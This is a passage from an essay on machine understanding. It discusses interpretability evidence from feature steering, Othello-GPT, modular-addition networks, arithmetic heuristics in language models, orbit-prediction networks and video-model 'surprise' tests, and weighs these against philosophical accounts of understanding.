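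A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. An engineer might tell the pressure in the tank from the warmth of a pump's casing, even though nothing at the plant responds to that warmth. So researchers also change the model's internal activity and observe the effect. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a feature in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the team held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

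That test is crude, because a part pushed so far beyond its normal range may have effects it never has in ordinary use. Kenneth Li and colleagues made a more delicate change in Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no board or rules. A move in Othello can flip several of the opponent's discs at once, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The researchers withheld about a quarter of the possible games from training, and the model still produced legal moves in them.

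Simple probes for black and white discs did badly. More complicated ones could recover the board, but they might have worked out much of it themselves rather than reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that simple probes succeeded if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Both teams also altered the model's internal record of the board, for instance by flipping one disc, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is good evidence that its moves depended on that record. Towards the end of a game, though, the model seemed to rely less on the record and more on shortcuts.

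### Three tiers and a committee

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three varieties of understanding, each of which builds on the one before.

- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which a thing can appear. The bridge feature is their main example.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. Some facts are fixed during training. A layer of the network can learn to turn a strong signal in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction into a strong signal in the "San Francisco" direction. Others, like the Othello board, change while the model is running.
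- Principled understanding connects many facts through a compact method that produces them all.

The lower tiers of understanding require little. If a learned link between a bridge and a city is a kind of understanding, Ames's link between the light and the valve may be one too. Beckmann and Queloz could accept this, because they don't think having one kind of understanding means having the others.

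They also found that a model's better mechanisms don't replace its worse ones. The same model can contain memorised passages, shortcuts based on superficial patterns, and general methods, and it often uses several of them at once. They compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

One mechanism inside a model can override another. Researchers found a circuit, a group of parts that together carry out one computation, that correctly handled the form of logical arguments. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions", because mechanisms that responded to the content overrode the circuit. In another experiment, Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the weights (numbers set during training) that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse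 at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

Part of the model treats valid arguments correctly, but the model still sometimes rejects valid arguments, so there is no simple answer to whether it understands logic. People also rely on a mixture of understanding and habit to some extent. On the night of the fire, for example, Carr might act out of habit before she applies what she understands. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ because they can override their shortcuts and look for fewer, more general principles, whereas language models seem to lack this kind of central control.

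Part of that contrast is out of date. They distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which means finding a new principle on the spot, and they report that language models were weak at the fluid kind. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out compact rules for games it had never seen. But a model could find a new principle and still have shortcuts that sometimes override it, so this success doesn't rule out such shortcuts in GPT-6 Astra.

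### Two ways to add

The best evidence for principled understanding comes from a very small network. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn plus 13, so the answer is 13. They gave the network examples from the addition table but no rules.

An AI system trained to do sums soon got every training example right but still failed on sums it hadn't seen, as we would expect if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which worked against storing answers one by one.

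Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as an angle, so that the number a becomes a/113 of a full turn, and combines two angles using rules from trigonometry such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five different values of k. The correct answer scores 1 for every k. For 55 + 71 with k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort, but larger values of k separate neighbours better. They also create false peaks. With k = 2, the answer 69 scores 0.998, but it scores almost −1 with k = 1. Only 13 does well every time.

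The researchers disabled parts of the network at different points in training to follow how the method developed. The network first memorised answers, then formed the general method alongside them, and finally the memorised answers faded. The jump in accuracy on new sums came mostly in the last stage, so for a while the network had a general method that didn't yet show in its results on those sums. Its score on the practised sums was perfect almost throughout, so an observer could not have detected these changes from that score.

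Larger language models seem to add differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four of them answering short sums in a single step, without written working. The researchers gave a model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one part's output with that part's output for a different sum, and measured how far the answer shifted. In the model they examined most closely, the parts that mattered accounted for 96% of its performance on these sums. Within the later layers, about 1.5% of the neurons, the smallest units of the network, were enough.

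Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to other patterns in the numbers. Each made the right answer, 158, slightly more likely, and their combined effect was enough to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. They call the result a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules rather than a single method or a memorised table.

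Beckmann and Queloz describe something similar in Claude 3.5. To add 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, while another computes the last digit, 5. Together these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The two designs should fail on different unfamiliar sums. The small network can add any two numbers on its clock, including pairs that were not in its training data, but it cannot represent 114, and a clock with 114 hours would require new training. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit should handle many kinds of sum, as long as its estimate is less than five away from the correct answer. If its estimate for 36 + 59 were 88, the model would answer 85, which is ten too low. Rules tied to particular ranges may not help with numbers larger than any they cover.

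The second model may still have some understanding of addition. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, and a person adding in her head may also combine a rough total with a last digit. If the partial rules together always determined the right answer, it would be hard to say why they weren't an algorithm. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is weaker evidence of understanding, because it captures nothing about why those sums come out as they do.

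### Orbits without gravity

Researchers can also learn about a system's structure from how it learns a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a system that has grasped how a domain works should use that knowledge when learning something new about the domain from a few examples.

Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were extremely accurate in systems it hadn't seen. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planet would stay where it was.

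Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Five samples of the answers gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simple method that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

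Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a patchwork of task-specific rules. But it had little need for Newton's law in training. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse that Kepler's laws would have predicted. As with 1,000 ordinary alarms, success on these orbits couldn't distinguish someone who knew the deeper law from someone who knew only the pattern. The result shows that a network can predict orbits very well without learning Newton's law, but it doesn't show that this one grasped nothing about orbits.

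Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Its internal map of space was still badly blurred after training. Liu and colleagues supplied the numerical coordinates directly, and added noise to past positions during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received, and used probes to look for the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse. A probe scores 1 if it can read off the quantity perfectly.

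| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is fairly simple. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, but one given only two has to compute the acceleration, which in this case amounts to computing the force.

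The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better over long stretches, because noise affected it less. If understanding were only accurate expectation, it would understand the planets better than the network that computed forces. Liu and colleagues think the reverse, and speculate that the second network would do better in situations unlike its training, but they didn't test this. They also didn't repeat the test that the original network had failed, which was to apply the law to a new task. Every sun in their data pulled equally strongly, so their network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

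Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, all now superseded. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten of the corresponding forces, and asked it to fill in the remaining forces. The results were mostly poor, although the models could surely have stated Newton's law. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have known the law and failed to see that it applied, like the surprised pilots who knew how to recover from a stall.

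The same study complicates the evidence from Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained models that had learned the game to reproduce the board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The models seemed to have kept what they needed for the next move and represented the rest less accurately. Yet what they had kept was useful for another task. A network that had first learned to predict Othello moves could identify which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that hadn't.

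### Is prediction error surprise?

Perhaps researchers can look inside a system for surprise as well as understanding. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) adapts a method psychologists use with infants. Researchers show a video model two scenes that are identical except that something impossible happens in one. The model predicts what will come next, and the researchers treat its prediction error as surprise. If the error is larger for the impossible scene, they credit the model with understanding the principle that the scene violates.

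The measure can be fragile because the verdict depends only on which scene has the higher average error. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plots the error frame by frame for several versions of V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. The curves for possible and impossible scenes looked much alike, whether or not the models classified the pair correctly, so a little noise could reverse the verdict.

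Even a large and reliable difference would not by itself show surprise in our sense. Surprise needs something in the agent that compares the expectation with the event, and in these tests the researchers make the comparison. The model supplies a prediction, and nothing else in it needs to change when the prediction is wrong. If nothing does, the error is like the 6.64 bits that someone calculated a week after Ames's quiet night. Infant studies are different because they measure a response by the infants themselves, which is how long they look.

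During training, a procedure compares each prediction with the outcome and adjusts the model's weights, so one could say that the model and the procedure together detect errors and learn from them. That procedure is no longer running when the researchers show the model their impossible scenes.

A system that detects a mismatch itself is surprised even if it does nothing about it, although the surprise is then useless. If only the researchers have calculated the error, the system isn't surprised.

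Interventions could help tell these apart. Researchers could look for a feature that becomes more active when something impossible happens, then suppress it and see whether the model's later predictions change. If they did, the feature would serve some of the functions of surprise. Beckmann and Queloz mention evidence that language models have features that track confidence in an answer, so a feature for failed expectations is plausible.

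### What counts as part of the system?

The philosopher David Freeborn applies a similar restriction to understanding. In the account that Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes, a system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the thing.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
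3. Stable links connect the parts of the model to the parts of the thing, such as the routine that turns a camera image into numbers.
4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

The fourth condition excludes anything that only an investigator can work out. A probe that researchers train afterwards may show that a network contains certain information, but this doesn't show that the network itself can extract it.

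This is hard to apply consistently. Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 parameters on points in and around a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Each example gave a point and a number, which was zero on the surface of the torus. The surface Freeborn reconstructed from the network's outputs had exactly one hole, though no example had mentioned holes. Freeborn says the network gained a structural understanding of this fact. But a separate program drew the surface and counted the hole. Freeborn mostly treats that program as part of the system, but in a footnote describes the drawing step as a tool of the human investigator. If that step is only a tool, the network alone doesn't seem to meet the fourth condition.

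To test for memorising, Freeborn asks whether a system's predictions survive changes that shouldn't matter. If p̂(ω) is what the system predicts in situation ω, and π is a change that leaves the property in question as it was, then we should find that

p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω)).

A jammed switch doesn't change the pressure in the tank, so Carr would pass this test and anyone who judged the pressure by the light would fail. Freeborn accepts that the choice of changes depends on our interests. A system understands more when it survives a wider range of changes and captures what stays the same more compactly.

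On this account, neural networks often understand things, but in a "fractured" way. They capture real regularities, but often in terms that don't match the natural parts of the subject, and they rely on many local patterns where a scientist would want a few general principles. Most of the evidence from arithmetic, Othello and orbits fits this description. The small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock is an exception, perhaps because it had only one thing to learn and its training penalized untidy solutions.

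### Would it matter if the answers were always right?

Koralus, who thinks competence is what we should care about, could accept all these findings and still doubt their importance. If a collection of partial rules gave the right answer to every sum anyone ever set, only engineers would have a reason to care that the system worked that way. On this view, internal structure matters only because it makes competence robust.

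One reply is that nobody can test a model on every sum. If we know that a model combines an estimate with a last digit, we know to check for answers that are wrong by ten. If we know that a general method has formed alongside memorised answers, we can expect success that the test scores don't yet show. Koralus can agree, since this reply treats the inside of a system as evidence of its competence.

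The circuit for logical arguments is a harder case for that view, because the model has the structure but lacks robust competence. A model with the circuit and a model with nothing like it might reject the same valid arguments, but the first would only need to stop other mechanisms from interfering, while the second would have to learn some logic. We drew the same distinction between a pilot who needs a warning and one who needs a lesson. Koralus could still describe this difference in terms of competence, by saying that the first model is closer to being competent. Beckmann and Queloz would say that the first model already has some understanding, though not enough to earn the trust we would give a person who reasoned the same way, because we can't tell which mechanism produced its correct answers.

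An engineer choosing a controller for the water plant could use both ideas. Suppose she finds a feature that tracks the pressure even when the alarm light is off, and the controller stops opening the valve when she suppresses that feature. She has some reason to expect the controller to cope with faults she never tested. But she would also have to find out whether it contains a simple rule about the light, and when that rule would override the pressure feature.
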